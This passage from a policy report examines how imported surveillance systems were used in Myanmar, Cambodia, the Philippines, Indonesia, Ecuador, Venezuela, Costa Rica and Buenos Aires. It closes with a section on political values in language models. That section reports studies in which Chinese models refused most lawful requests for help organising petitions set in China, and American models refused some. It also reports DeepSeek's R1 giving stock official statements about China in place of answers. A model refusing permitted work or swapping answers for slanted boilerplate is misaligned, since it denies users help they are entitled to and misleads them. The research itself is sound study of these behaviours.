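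Myanmar is good evidence that local rulers decide what the tools are for. A government bought the cameras to fight crime, and they became more dangerous when soldiers with different aims took them over. The case also supports the argument about institutions, because the main legal restraint on surveillance lasted less than two weeks under the new rulers.

#### The Geedge files

The leak from Geedge Networks provides much better evidence about Myanmar's internet filter. *Silk Road of Surveillance* (2025), by the covert activist group Justice For Myanmar, uses the leaked files to reconstruct how the company installed it. Geedge ran a pilot between June and November 2022, more than a year after the coup. Its technicians taught staff at the National Cyber Security Center how to block VPNs, restrict YouTube and control voice calls on Viber, a messaging app. Six telecom companies took part in 2022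 and at least 13 by 2024, with equipment in 26 data centres.

In each data centre, a device on the fibre-optic line copies the traffic for Geedge's machines to inspect. Staff at the cyber security centre control the network from Yangon and Naypyidaw, and can locate a phone in real time from the mast it is using.

The files include a list of 55 applications that Geedge gave the junta as priorities for blocking, among them popular VPNs and the encrypted messaging app Signal. This is the closest Geedge comes to suggesting targets, but it tailored its demonstrations to the centre's requirements, so the client may have asked for the list. The list also covers tools rather than people or opinions. The junta had been blocking Facebook and independent news sites on and off since the coup, and would have wanted to stop people getting around those blocks regardless of who sold it the filter.

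Censorship in Myanmar predates both Geedge's filter and the junta. In 2020, under the elected government, reports emerged that the internet provider Frontiir was blocking websites on official orders. That year the state phone company worked with Cognyte, an Israeli firm, on a gateway that would let the army tap calls in real time. On the day of the coup, providers cut the internet when the army told them to.

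Geedge's equipment made the censorship more effective. Human Rights Myanmar's *Myanmar freedom on the net 2025* (2025), a summary of Freedom House's country report, attributes a new block on VPNs to the inspection technology and describes a shift "from basic to advanced digital repression". Myanmar scored 9 out of 100. It had already tied with China as one of the worst countries in 2024, so its score could not fall much further. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2026* (2026) still ranks both countries at the bottom, now with Iran.

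Some of the gravest harm that Justice For Myanmar describes did not require Chinese equipment. Telenor, a Norwegian phone company, operated in Myanmar at the time of the coup. It gave the junta the traffic data of 1,300 customers or blocked their phones, according to documents obtained by the Norwegian broadcaster NRK. Justice For Myanmar links data from Telenor to the arrest of two democracy activists whom the junta later executed. It also cites a count of nearly 1,500 arrests between 2022 and 2024 for content on Facebook, TikTok and Telegram, where officers can find public posts without any filter.

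Investors from democracies also have stakes in the network. Frontiir has received about $40 million in development finance from Britain, Norway and Denmark. It denies having Geedge equipment on its premises, but Justice For Myanmar and InterSecLab conclude from the files that the denial is false. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Company Response* records that several other operators, including the partly army-owned Mytel, did not respond to the allegations.

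The files contain clearer signs of dependence than of value transfer. Geedge promised a three-year warranty with monthly updates and visits from technicians. After that, it expects the ministry to buy a support package that puts two Geedge engineers in Myanmar. The control network is probably isolated from the internet, which would make it harder for Geedge to maintain the system from China. If the warranty began with the 2022 pilot, it has expired. Knowing whether the ministry renewed it, or what stopped working if it did not, would show how much the junta relies on Geedge.

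### Cambodia

Cambodia's government decided to control internet traffic at a single point before it had the means to do so. *Government Confirms Controversial National Internet Gateway Plan Delayed* (Flynn and Phoung, 2022) reports that the telecom ministry began studying a National Internet Gateway in 2019 and had a draft decree by July 2020. All the country's traffic would pass through the state-run gateway. Prime Minister Hun Sen signed the decree on 16 February 2021, giving internet providers a year to connect.

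The ministry's reasons were partly financial. Its minister, Chea Vandeth, told phone companies that the draft was meant to raise national revenue and improve internet speed, and he promised to keep the connection fee low, according to The Phnom Penh Post. He later said that the gateway would prevent illegal gambling and child abuse online, and that the government had already acted against websites that violated "the national interest".

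Cambodia's internet gateway resembles China's Great Firewall because the state would monitor traffic at a point that users can't easily avoid. The grounds for blocking are very broad, covering connections that affect "safety, national revenue, social order, dignity, culture, tradition and customs", according to Human Rights Watch's *Cambodia internet censorship control expanded* (2021). National revenue is an unusual reason for censorship, and its inclusion suggests that the drafters had the state's income in mind as well as criticism of the state.

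Officials denied that they were copying China. The foreign ministry said that "almost every country" has such a gateway, which is hard to reconcile with Ben Wagner's observation that filters on the general public's internet are rare. Cambodia does seem to see China as an example. The preface to its digital government policy for 2022 to 2035 presents China as a success, according to *The Digital Silk Road* (2024), a report by the free speech organisation ARTICLE 19. Huawei is also the country's only authorised cloud provider, and some Cambodian activists fear that Chinese support will make a real firewall possible later.

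However, the policy appeared in early 2022, a year after the decree. ARTICLE 19 believes China is spreading its model through the region, but accepts that governments decide whether to adopt the tools of repression. Drafts and meeting records from 2019 and 2020 would show whether Chinese advisers helped write the decree.

On 15 February 2022, the day before the gateway was due to open, the ministry postponed it and blamed Covid-19. A news summary on Open Development Cambodia also mentions possible disruption to internet traffic, and The Cambodia Daily's *Cambodia determined to implement China-style 'Great Firewall' despite glitches* reports technical problems. The ministry had begun recruiting cloud and data specialists only two months earlier, so it probably did not have a finished system from China or anywhere else. Rights groups and technology companies had criticised the plan, but the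 government did not withdraw it. Wan and Mok (2022), in *Internet Impact Brief*, noted that the decree remained in force.

The plan returned in 2025, when Hun Sen's son Hun Manet was prime minister. Freedom House cites an October Nikkei Asia report that Cambodia had revived it, and CEPA's *Authoritarians are ramping up online censorship* says the government had issued construction plans.

Cambodia already had other ways to punish online critics. *The National Internet Gateway and the Future of Digital Authoritarianism in Cambodia*, an article in the Kyoto Review of Southeast Asia, lists several, including defamation provisions in the penal code and a constitutional duty to uphold the national interest. The case mainly supports the view that local rulers decide how such systems are used, though China may well have provided the gateway's design. If a Chinese company builds the gateway, researchers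 will be able to compare what Cambodia blocks afterwards with what it blocked before.

### The Philippines

The Safe Philippines project had a Chinese loan and a Chinese contractor, but its model was Davao, the city that Rodrigo Duterte had governed and IBM had equipped. Duterte promised during the 2016 presidential campaign to extend Davao's approach to the whole country, and the interior department submitted a feasibility study for a national version that December. *Are the Risks of the Safe Philippines Project Worth the Potential Benefits?* (2021), a study by the Manila-based Stratbase ADR Institute, calls Davao's command centre the project's presumed blueprint. It adds that no baseline data existed to show whether the centre had improved the city's response to crime.

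Chinese finance then limited the choice of contractor. In July 2018 the Chinese embassy supplied a shortlist of companies that China's Commerce Ministry recommended. The interior department allowed only Chinese state-owned corporations to bid, and nine days after it began accepting bids it chose China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation. The company signed a contract worth about $397 million for a project with 12,000 cameras. The department disqualified Huawei as a bidder but kept it as the equipment supplier. Jili describes the same loss of competition in Kenya. Filipino legislators had made the restricted bidding possible in the Philippines through a foreign aid law that lets the president waive the usual procurement rules.

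In January 2019 the Senate tried to stop the project by adding provisions to the national budget that would block payment, as *Senate blocks funds for China CCTV project* (2019) reports. One would have barred spending on surveillance systems from suppliers involved in hacking or espionage, according to AidData's *China Eximbank provides $257.9 million preferential buyer's credit*. Duterte vetoed this restriction that May. The restriction, like the interior secretary's assurances, addressed foreign spying but not how local police might use the cameras.

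The project still had to meet the government's conditions, including a radio spectrum permit and signed agreements with the cities involved. The planning agency did not confirm until August 2020 that the interior department had met them. In June 2021, two and a half years after the contract, the Export-Import Bank of China agreed to lend $275.9 million over 20 years at 2 percent interest. The loan covered 16 local governments but not Davao, the city that had inspired the project.

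In May 2022, near the end of Duterte's term, the interior department abandoned the project because the funding had come too late. An official told the broadcaster Teleradyo that the department would still "highly recommend" it to the incoming president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr. (Tupas, *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project*, 2022). The loan ended on 21 July, three weeks after Marcos took office, according to a table from the Philippine planning department (DEPDev, *Financial Performance of Ongoing NG Project Loans*, 2023). The government had not drawn any of the money (DEPDev, *CY 2022 ODA Portfolio Review*, 2023).

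At most a small part of the project was built. The government launched a pilot in the city of Marikina in November 2019, and AidData mentions 234 cameras there, but it is unclear whether they were installed or only planned. Even if all 234 were installed, they would be about 2 percent of the number intended for the whole project.

Philippine officials still wanted such a system after the loan ended and a new president took office. In 2023 Metro Manila's development authority opened a command centre with more than 400 cameras, and it plans to add face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Philippines unveils new CCTV system command center, plans facial recognition procurement*. Marcos's interior secretary, Jonvic Remulla, wants one camera for every 1,000 square metres in strategic areas across the country, SunStar's *DILG 'investing heavily' to boost public safety* reports. Covering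 all of Metro Manila at that density would take about 620,000 cameras. In September 2025 the interior department also launched a single national emergency number, according to DILG's *Remulla targets stronger 911 in 2026*. The Chinese project was meant to link its cameras to the emergency service.

The Philippine case therefore supports the view that local rulers decide. Officials wanted networked cameras before the Chinese loan and still wanted them after it ended. The case gives less support to the argument about institutions, because the president overrode the Senate and the department blamed late funding for the project's failure. The political dispute may have caused some of that delay, but the published record doesn't show how much. Because the project failed, the case also can't show how Philippine police would have used 12,000 cameras.

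### Indonesia

Indonesia received $391 million from Huawei between 2000 and 2017, about a quarter of the value of all the projects that Carter and Carter studied. Most of it was a single supplier credit of $300 million in 2009, which let the state-owned phone company PT Telkom buy equipment and pay for it later. The credit came six years before Beijing launched the Digital Silk Road and five years before Joko Widodo became president. Carter and Carter offer his plans for the technology industry as part of the explanation, but those plans can't account for most of the money.

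Low prices and courses for universities and government agencies helped Huawei become the largest supplier of telecom equipment in Indonesia by 2022. In 2020 it committed to training 100,000 Indonesians in digital skills. Such courses could spread a supplier's ideas about how to run a network, but they also produce engineers who can maintain one without the supplier. Whether Telkom's staff can now service or replace Huawei's equipment themselves would help to show whether the training reduced Indonesia's dependence or deepened it.

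Cooperation between the two governments has since moved closer to surveillance. At a 2023 forum in Beijing, China and Indonesia promised to work together on 5G, smart cities and AI, according to Global Voices' *How China's model of internet censorship is getting traction in Asia* (2025). This promise doesn't show what Indonesia bought or how its police used it.

The political result is much harder to establish, because Carter and Carter's finding for democracies is an average in which Indonesia counts as one country, however much money it received. The next step is to compare Indonesia's own scores with the predicted ones. If filtering or monitoring rose well above the prediction after 2009, the largest recipient changed in a way that the average does not show.

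For now, Indonesia weakly supports the view that institutions determine the effect of imported technology. The case also mainly concerns phone networks, so it provides little evidence about how an elected government uses face recognition.

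## Case studies from Latin America

Myanmar's cameras passed from an elected government to a junta. In Ecuador, the same surveillance network has operated under four elected presidents who disagreed about whether to side with China or the United States. It is therefore a longer test of whether a system's uses change with its rulers.

### Ecuador

Ecuador's ECU 911 network combines a national emergency number with street cameras. Rafael Correa, president from 2007 to 2017, opened its first centre in February 2012. By then his government had declined to renew an agreement that let American forces use an air base and had turned to China for loans.

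*La cooperación entre Ecuador y China en tecnologías de seguridad* (Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane, 2023), a study in the security journal *URVIO*, traces the project to 2008, when a commission of Ecuadorian officials began studying similar systems in Argentina, Brazil, China, England, Spain and the United States. Some of them saw the one Beijing was using for that year's Olympic Games and were interested. China offered to finance an Ecuadorian version on condition that a state company, China National Electronics Import & Export Corporation (CEIEC), built it. The China Development Bank then lent an estimated $240 million. Ecuadorian oil helped pay for the system, according to *The Weight of China in Ecuador*, an article in the American military magazine *Diálogo Américas*.

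Ecuador already had street surveillance on a small scale before ECU 911, with 136 cameras in Quito in 2008. By 2016 ECU 911 had 16 centres and about 4,600 cameras, and it later grew to about 6,400 cameras. CEIEC wrote the software that runs the centres and assembled equipment from mostly Chinese suppliers, including Huawei, though the data storage came from the American company Hewlett-Packard.

Ecuadorian officials set the requirements for ECU 911. A former director told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that officials copied British practice for the cameras and American practice for the emergency line. A small group of technicians trained in China, and Britain's College of Policing sent specialists to Ecuador to teach camera operators. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane conclude that critics have no basis for calling ECU 911 an authoritarian model imported from China. This is persuasive as an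 account of the purchase, because officials compared systems in six countries before choosing. They had less freedom in choosing the builder, because the loan was conditional on hiring CEIEC.

The study is weaker on how Correa's government used the cameras. *Made in China, Exported to the World*, a New York Times investigation (Mozur, Kessel and Chan, 2019), found that the footage went to the police and also to Senain, the domestic intelligence agency, which under Correa had a long record of following and intimidating political opponents. *In a Secret Bunker in the Andes* (Kessel, 2019) describes how the reporters discovered that one wall in the agency's bunker was really a window, and that what they saw "broke our story open".

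Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane object that the reporters worked while Correa's bitter rival was in power and consulted nobody from Correa's side. An intelligence official told them that the intelligence agency, Senain, rarely used the footage, which had little strategic value, and relied on IBM's Watson software for its daily analysis. But the official also confirmed the newspaper's central finding, that Senain had access to the footage. The study quotes five people, all current or former officials, none of whom says that Senain followed them. It is therefore well established that Senain had access, but not how often it used that access against opponents.

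Correa created both Senain and ECU 911, so there is little record of how the agency behaved before it had the cameras. Neither account suggests that it learned from China whom to monitor. If Senain did use the footage against opponents, that was a capability effect.

#### Three more presidents

Lenín Moreno won the presidency in 2017 with Correa's support, then broke with him and moved Ecuador back towards the United States. In April 2019 Moreno said that the previous government had used ECU 911 for espionage and that his own did not, according to Global Voices' *'We are living under constant video surveillance in Ecuador'* (2022). An ECU 911 official later told Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane that the network had played a leading part during the large protests that October, as it had during the 2016 earthquake and the pandemic. The official may have meant sending ambulances or finding protesters.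 Without records of what operators searched for that month, the only evidence that the political use had stopped is Moreno's statement.

Moreno's government also found out how much it depended on the system's builder, CEIEC. The company's technical support ran until December 2018, and officials did not renew it because they thought CEIEC had raised the price arbitrarily. Ecuador held the source code, but its technicians had never changed it themselves. Álvarez-Velasco and Vila-Seoane suspect that CEIEC was trying to profit from this. Modernising the system without the company would mean replacing all the equipment. Officials considered this possible, but it would be extremely expensive.

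The study's broader argument is that the system rose and decayed with Ecuador's foreign policy. In this account, Correa's distance from Washington made a Chinese partner attractive, and Moreno's return to the American side ended the partnership. The dates support the claim about Correa better than the claim about Moreno. Support for the system lapsed nearly four months before The New York Times published its investigation, and almost two years before the United States imposed sanctions on CEIEC over its work in Venezuela. Ecuador had also joined China's Belt and Road programme in 2018. Budget cuts and the price of the contract explain the lapse at least as well as diplomacy does. The sanctions did make the lapse harder to reverse, because Ecuador uses the dollar as its currency.

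Guillermo Lasso, president from 2021 to 2023, kept the system but was slow to upgrade it. In May 2021 a member of the National Assembly said that about 1,000 cameras, or 17 percent, had outlived their service life, and by early 2023 officials were still only planning an upgrade. Global Voices noted in April 2022 that journalists had not yet reported on surveillance practices under Lasso. His government may have used the cameras with restraint, or journalists may not have investigated.

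Daniel Noboa, who succeeded Lasso, has expanded the system. In Decree 397, he gave ECU 911 access to city governments' cameras and asked it to introduce live surveillance with face and number-plate recognition, according to Primicias' *Cámaras de videovigilancia de los municipios serán controladas por el ECU 911*. Primicias' *Unas 50.000 cámaras serán parte del sistema unificado de vigilancia* reports that the unified network would include at least 50,000 cameras. The decree also allows video surveillance only when there are reasonable signs of a crime, which is hard to reconcile with live face recognition because it scans everyone who walks past.

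In August 2026 Noboa's interior minister, John Reimberg, took over Quito's municipal camera centre. He alleged that former Senain staff had used it as a "mirror room", a second place to watch the feeds, to spy on citizens and on Correa's opponents. La República's *Reimberg decomisa las cámaras del Municipio* (2026) reports that the city government denied this, said the minister had presented no evidence, and added that ECU 911 already had access to and control over the city's 632 cameras. A month earlier, the head of ECU 911 had told legislators about an intelligence report on a similar room in Guayaquil's city hall (Romero Páez, *Cámaras de Segura EP*, 2026). Moreno and Noboa both accused Correa's camp of spying through the cameras, but neither gave them up.

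*Más de 6 000 cámaras del ECU 911 vigilan la jornada electoral* (Clavijo, 2026) reports that more than 6,000 ECU 911 cameras were running on election day, 29 November 2026, and that operators had assigned 1,285 of them to the areas around polling places. The stated purpose was to follow emergencies and incidents during the vote. The number of cameras still running suggests that losing CEIEC's support did not disable the network, unless Ecuador has since replaced much of the equipment.

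The case for value transfer in Ecuador rests mainly on training. Autonomía Digital's *The Impact of China's Digital Security Model in Ecuador* (2026) argues that hundreds of officials trained in China between 2011 and 2025 and adopted a view of security in which the state identifies risks before they materialise. Reimberg, an Ecuadorian minister, expressed a similar view in El Heraldo's *Asume control del centro de cámaras de seguridad de Quito* (2026), saying that Quito's cameras exist to anticipate crime and not just to record it. But Autonomía Digital gives no references, and American companies have marketed predictive policing too. Organised crime has also caused a wave of violence in Ecuador since 2020, which gives a minister reason to promise prevention with or without Chinese training.

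A regulation that Ecuador adopted in 2026 may provide a better test of whether the builder's design matters. It requires impact assessments for face recognition, strict limits on how long the state keeps data, and human oversight of decisions that rely on algorithms. Autonomía Digital expects these rules to be difficult to apply to CEIEC's closed software. If the software cannot delete footage on schedule or log who searched for whom, its design will obstruct Ecuador's own policy, much as Winner would predict. Officials will be responsible instead if the software has these features and they leave them off.

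So far, the evidence from Ecuador mostly supports the view that local rulers decide, though there is also strong evidence that the country depends on its supplier. Presidents have all wanted the cameras, whether they were close to Beijing or Washington, and the largest planned expansion came under Noboa, long after Correa's alliance with China had ended.

### Venezuela

CEIEC sold similar systems to Venezuela, but the more important import there is an identity card, the *carnet de la patria* ("fatherland card"). It is the best candidate for value transfer in any of the three regions because a 2018 Reuters investigation traced how the idea reached Venezuela from China.

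In 2008 President Hugo Chávez sent officials to study China's national identity card. According to an investigation quoted by Packt Hub, he wanted to provide papers for the millions of Venezuelans who lacked the documents they needed to vote or open a bank account. The delegation visited the Shenzhen headquarters of ZTE, a Chinese company, and learned how China was using smart cards. "They were looking to have citizen control," Anthony Daquin, a Venezuelan adviser on the trip, told Reuters, as quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese telecoms giant ZTE is helping Venezuela build a system*. Daquin said that intelligence agents detained and beat him the next year, after he had raised concerns, and that he then fled the country. Government spokespeople would not comment.

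The project then stalled for years. In 2017, under Chávez's successor Nicolás Maduro, the government hired ZTE to build a database of citizens' personal information and a mobile payment system for use with the new card. Privacy International's *Venezuela hires Chinese telco ZTE to implement ID database* reports that the state phone company, Cantv, was to manage the database, and that the work was part of a $70 million programme to improve national security.

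Venezuela's Carnet de la Patria carries a personal QR code and sends data about its holder to government servers. Caracas Chronicles' *Reuters Confirms the Carnet de la Patria Is Utterly Evil* (2018), a hostile but specific summary, reports that the system stores family details, employment and income, property, medical history, state benefits, social media presence and membership of a political party. The government increasingly tied the card to subsidised food, health care and other programmes that most Venezuelans needed to survive. A government has little need to know people's party membership to give them food, so recording it is the clearest sign of a political purpose.

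Venezuela's government was sorting citizens by loyalty and trying to punish opponents at least four years before its delegation visited Shenzhen in 2008, which suggests that this purpose did not come from China. In 2004, Chávez's government circulated a list of several million people who had signed petitions to remove him from office. The economists Hsieh, Miguel, Ortega and Rodríguez later matched those names to household surveys and found that the signers' earnings fell by about 5 percent after the list came out.

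The card's use in elections also has no obvious Chinese source. Before the presidential vote of May 2018, officials including Maduro implied that they would use data from the card to monitor and pressure voters, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018). The card's Twitter account promoted Maduro's candidacy. During local elections the previous December, queues to check the card in Caracas were longer than the queues to vote, according to an article from the news site Efecto Cocuyo cited in the OAS's *Preliminary Report on the Venezuelan Migrant and Refugee Crisis in the Region*. China has no contested presidential elections, so Venezuelan officials could hardly have learned there how to get supporters to the polls.

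They may well have learned the method. An official with a list of names has to look people up one at a time, whereas a card that people must show to collect food links each transaction to a central record. It reaches the poorest citizens first because they need the food most. The card greatly increases the capability of officials, and the idea of using a smart card may have been borrowed. The World reported that critics also feared a score, like those in China's social credit schemes, that would decide who received basic services. But officials can withhold food from opponents without a score, using only a record of party membership.

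ZTE's contract and the ministry's specifications could help show who asked for the party entry. If ZTE proposed it, the builder helped shape the card's politics. If Venezuelan officials did, ZTE supplied a database to a customer that already knew what it wanted to record. Chávez's movement governed from the visit to the card's launch, so no change of government in those years can help separate the two explanations.

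### Costa Rica

Carter and Carter describe Costa Rica as a large Huawei customer whose institutions stopped a president from misusing data. The institutions did act, but Huawei does not seem to have been involved.

Costa Rican President Carlos Alvarado signed a decree in October 2019 creating a data analysis unit in the presidency to base public policy on statistics. The official gazette published it on 17 February 2020. The decree gave the unit access to "confidential information available to public institutions when so required", without specifying which information, and the unit's director answered only to the president. After a news site described the text, critics questioned the unit's purpose and scope, and the government repealed the decree that Friday, according to The Tico Times' *After public criticism, Costa Rican gov. repeals decree that created department* (2020).

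A week later prosecutors carried out ten raids, including on the presidential offices, the planning ministry and four homes. They were investigating eight people, including Alvarado, over possible violations of personal data and abuse of authority, according to The Tico Times' *Prosecutor's Office raids Costa Rican presidency for alleged violation of citizens' privacy* (2020). In an eight-hour appearance before a legislative commission in February 2021, Alvarado denied any espionage or electoral use of the data. He did admit errors over the clause on confidential records, according to Directorio Legislativo's *Costa Rica*. The commission could only write a report, since Costa Rica's constitution has no procedure for impeachment.

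Neither the reported terms of the decree nor the accounts of the raids mention a foreign supplier. The unit wanted records that ministries and other public bodies already held, and it could have analysed them on ordinary computers. Huawei's phone networks would have been of little use for this work. An inventory of the unit's software would show whether any of it came from a foreign supplier.

Costa Rica therefore partly supports the theory about institutional constraints. Journalists, prosecutors and legislators restrained an elected president within days of learning that he was collecting too much data. But they acted only after the government published the decree, four months after Alvarado signed it. They might never have learned of a confidential surveillance contract like the one in Mauritius. The affair also doesn't show how the same institutions would respond if police misused imported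 cameras.

### Buenos Aires

Courts in Buenos Aires have examined the Fugitive Facial Recognition System, which the city government created in 2019. The system compared faces on the city's street cameras with a national database of wanted people. When the software found a match, it raised an alarm and officers went to detain the person, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires' Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional*. The city's legislature later wrote the system into the local law on public security.

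Both the database and the system's matches contained errors. Canal Abierto's *Revés judicial para el Gran Hermano porteño* (2023) reports that 141 of the 1,648 people police detained through the system, about one in twelve, were not wanted for anything, according to figures from the groups that sued the city. In April 2022 a judge, Roberto Gallardo, suspended the system after police detained a woman who should not have been on the list, and called the city's conduct "illegitimate and arbitrary" (La Nación, *La justicia obligó al gobierno porteño a suspender el sistema de reconocimiento*, 2022).

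A digital rights group, the Observatorio de Derecho Informático Argentino, brought a broader case in December 2020. In September 2022, Judge Elena Liberatori ruled in *O.D.I.A. y otros contra GCBA sobre amparo* (2022) that the city had introduced the system without properly protecting residents' rights. An appeal court upheld the decision in April 2023. According to CELS's *The Court of Appeals of the City of Buenos Aires confirmed the* (2023), a statement by another of the claimants, the ruling confirmed that the city had operated the system outside its governing law and without oversight. The court allowed a restart only after the city met a series of conditions.

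The 2026 survey of 11 African countries found that almost none had a law written for such cameras. Buenos Aires had one, but the city broke it. The law still mattered because residents could sue the government and judges were willing to stop a police programme, which they have kept suspended. Biometric Update's *Buenos Aires' controversial facial recognition network remains in limbo* reports that a court left the suspension in place in February 2024 because the city and the claimants had not agreed on how to audit the technology. The article adds that officials had used the system to spy on members of civil society groups, which the search for fugitives cannot justify.

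The judges restrained the city without considering whose values the software might carry. In *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, Costa criticises the appeal ruling for not examining how the city had procured the software or the trade secrecy surrounding it. Both matter for tracing a builder's influence, because default settings are hard to study when the vendor can keep them secret. An independent audit could reveal these settings, so the dispute over how to conduct one may eventually produce better evidence about the software's design than the judgments did.

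The ruling has not ended demand for facial recognition elsewhere in Argentina. At the end of 2025, the capital's system was still off, but several provinces were adopting similar ones (Brodersen, 2025, *Reconocimiento facial*).

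## The political values found in language models, and whether local changes remove them

Outsiders can't check Buenos Aires' face recognition software for its builder's values while the vendor keeps its settings secret. Language models are easier to examine because anyone can ask them about Taiwan or a former dictator and read the answers. Since 2024, researchers have asked models from around the world many such questions and found political differences between different builders' models. The language of the question often affects the answer as much as the builder does. Even a slanted answer may not transfer the builder's values, because the recipient may ignore it.

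### Where politics gets into a model

A builder's politics can enter a model through its training text, its post-training, a filter around the builder's own service, or a law the builder must obey.

A model first trains on an enormous amount of text, and learns political phrasing along with grammar. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (Ko, 2026) analysed 740,000 Chinese web documents. Passages about Taiwan in Simplified characters (used in mainland China) contained Beijing's terms 3.7 times as often as those in Traditional characters (used in Taiwan). An American company that trains a model on the Chinese web also trains it on this phrasing, without choosing to.

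In post-training, developers reward some answers and discourage others. R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found that it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock reply on subjects sensitive in China, probably because of choices DeepSeek made during training. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identifies a pattern of internal activity linked to Chinese government positions in both R1 and Qwen3, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

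A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into and comes out of the model on the provider's website. For *Guided Intelligence*, a China Media Project report, Colville, Yang and colleagues asked the Chinese chatbot Kimi about Xinjiang and Taiwan on its international website. The answers began by drawing on foreign sources, then stopped, and a refusal replaced them. The model could evidently answer, and something outside it blocked the answers.

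China's 2023 rules on generative AI require public services to follow "core socialist values" and forbid content that could incite separatism. A company must file its model with the internet regulator before offering it to the public in China. According to Colville and colleagues, the filing includes at least 10,000 sensitive keywords that cut an answer short. A sample list of test questions, apparently from a committee under the regulator, includes, under separatism, a question about using social media to promote democracy in Taiwan.

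The United States government uses its buying power to influence the values in language models. President Donald Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that models should not favour. Companies that don't want federal contracts can ignore the order. But it is cheaper to sell everyone the same model, so changes made for the government could reach foreign buyers too. To find out whether they have, researchers would need to run the same test on American models from before and after the order.

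A ministry that downloads an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy and run, does not get the provider's filter, and China's regulator has no authority over the ministry. The parameters still reflect the training text and post-training, including anything the builder did at those stages to satisfy the law. A ministry that pays to use the model on the provider's computers may get the filter as well.

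### Comparing models by their builders' countries

The best-known comparison by country comes from Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. They asked 19 models for descriptions, not opinions, of 3,991 politicians, activists and other public figures, using plain requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed each description to the model that had written it and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. They did this in up to six languages and averaged the scores over 61 political labels, such as support for the European Union.

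Both the language and the builder's region affected how models rated people. Western models gave more favourable ratings than others to people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups. The sharpest contrast was between American models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese. The people the American models rated more favourably were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while those the Chinese models rated more favourably were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Because these two groups of models differed in both builder and language, the whole contrast can't be attributed to either one alone.

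Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini favoured people associated with inclusion and sustainability, while Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was more favourable to those who stood for national sovereignty and central authority. Among the Chinese models, Baidu's leaned towards China and Russia, and Alibaba's was more favourable to the United States and Europe. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was building for the Chinese market and Alibaba for customers abroad. A government choosing between Chinese models would therefore need to know more than their country of origin.

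Each model rated its own writing, which weakens the design. Two models could describe Snowden in much the same way but rate those descriptions differently for how positive they are. The list of people also includes few Africans. All 19 models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparisons between companies may no longer hold.

### What Chinese models refuse and repeat

More recent tests measure whether a model will help with political tasks. In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, such as organising a petition, then changed only the names of the cities and the government. They tested models including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.6.

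| Requests refused, in English | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it directed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so general caution can't explain the difference.

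The refusals also match a pattern political scientists have found in Chinese censorship, which restricts organising more than complaining. The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to mobilise people in support of the government, and 42 percent of requests that only criticised it. If these models have absorbed any single political norm, it is probably this one against collective action, though it seems much weaker outside China. Someone planning a petition in Nairobi or Manila would presumably face a refusal rate closer to the 24 percent found for foreign cities, but those included places like Washington and Atlanta, and the rate for an autocracy could differ.

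Broad comparisons between countries are less reliable than these matched requests. Liu and colleagues also tested whether Chinese models are especially reluctant about politics, compared with other harmful subjects. The gap between Chinese and American models was 18 points wider for political requests than for the others, but randomly assigning the eight models to two groups would produce a difference at least that large about a quarter of the time. The difference disappeared without two of the American models. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) likewise separates censorship from general caution, using 50 claims critical of China but grounded in fact. Ten of its 19 models treated these claims much like any other political topic, while censorship explained part of the low scores of two Chinese companies' models.

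Counting refusals misses most of R1's censorship. Naseh and colleagues collected about 10,030 questions on which R1 gave a censored answer and three other models raised no safety concern. In 97 percent of these cases, R1 did not refuse but gave a standard positive statement about China, such as that Taiwan has been Chinese since ancient times. Because the sample includes only questions that R1 censored, it can't be used to estimate how often R1 censors. *DeepSeeking Truth* (China Media Project, 2025) also describes a question about children who died in badly built schools in the 2008 Sichuan earthquake, which was answered with the official framing rather than refused.

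The US government has measured this kind of repetition. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models, but their rates were modest. On one set of questions, DeepSeek V3.1 matched party talking points in 5 percent of its English answers and 12 percent of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

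CAISI has a stake in the result. The commerce secretary announced the findings as proof that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, and the test looked for only one government's narratives. Still, university researchers without that stake have reached broadly similar findings. CAISI's later evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, from May 2026, covers ability and cost but reports nothing on political narratives, so CAISI's evaluations provide little evidence about political narratives in DeepSeek's newer models.

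China's official positions also appear in answers about other countries. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions*, about 80 percent of DeepSeek's answer to a question about Russia's attack on Ukraine consisted of Chinese talking points, although the question didn't mention China. Another answer used the phrase "we believe", as a foreign ministry spokesman would. The intelligence service chose these examples and doesn't report how many answers were unobjectionable.

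### American and European models under the same tests

Liu and colleagues' requests also test whether American models shield their own government as Chinese models do, and the American models don't appear to. They refused none of the requests set in democracies outside China, including those set in American cities, but refused 23 percent of those set in China. Concern for the safety of organisers there might explain these refusals, but the test can't confirm it.

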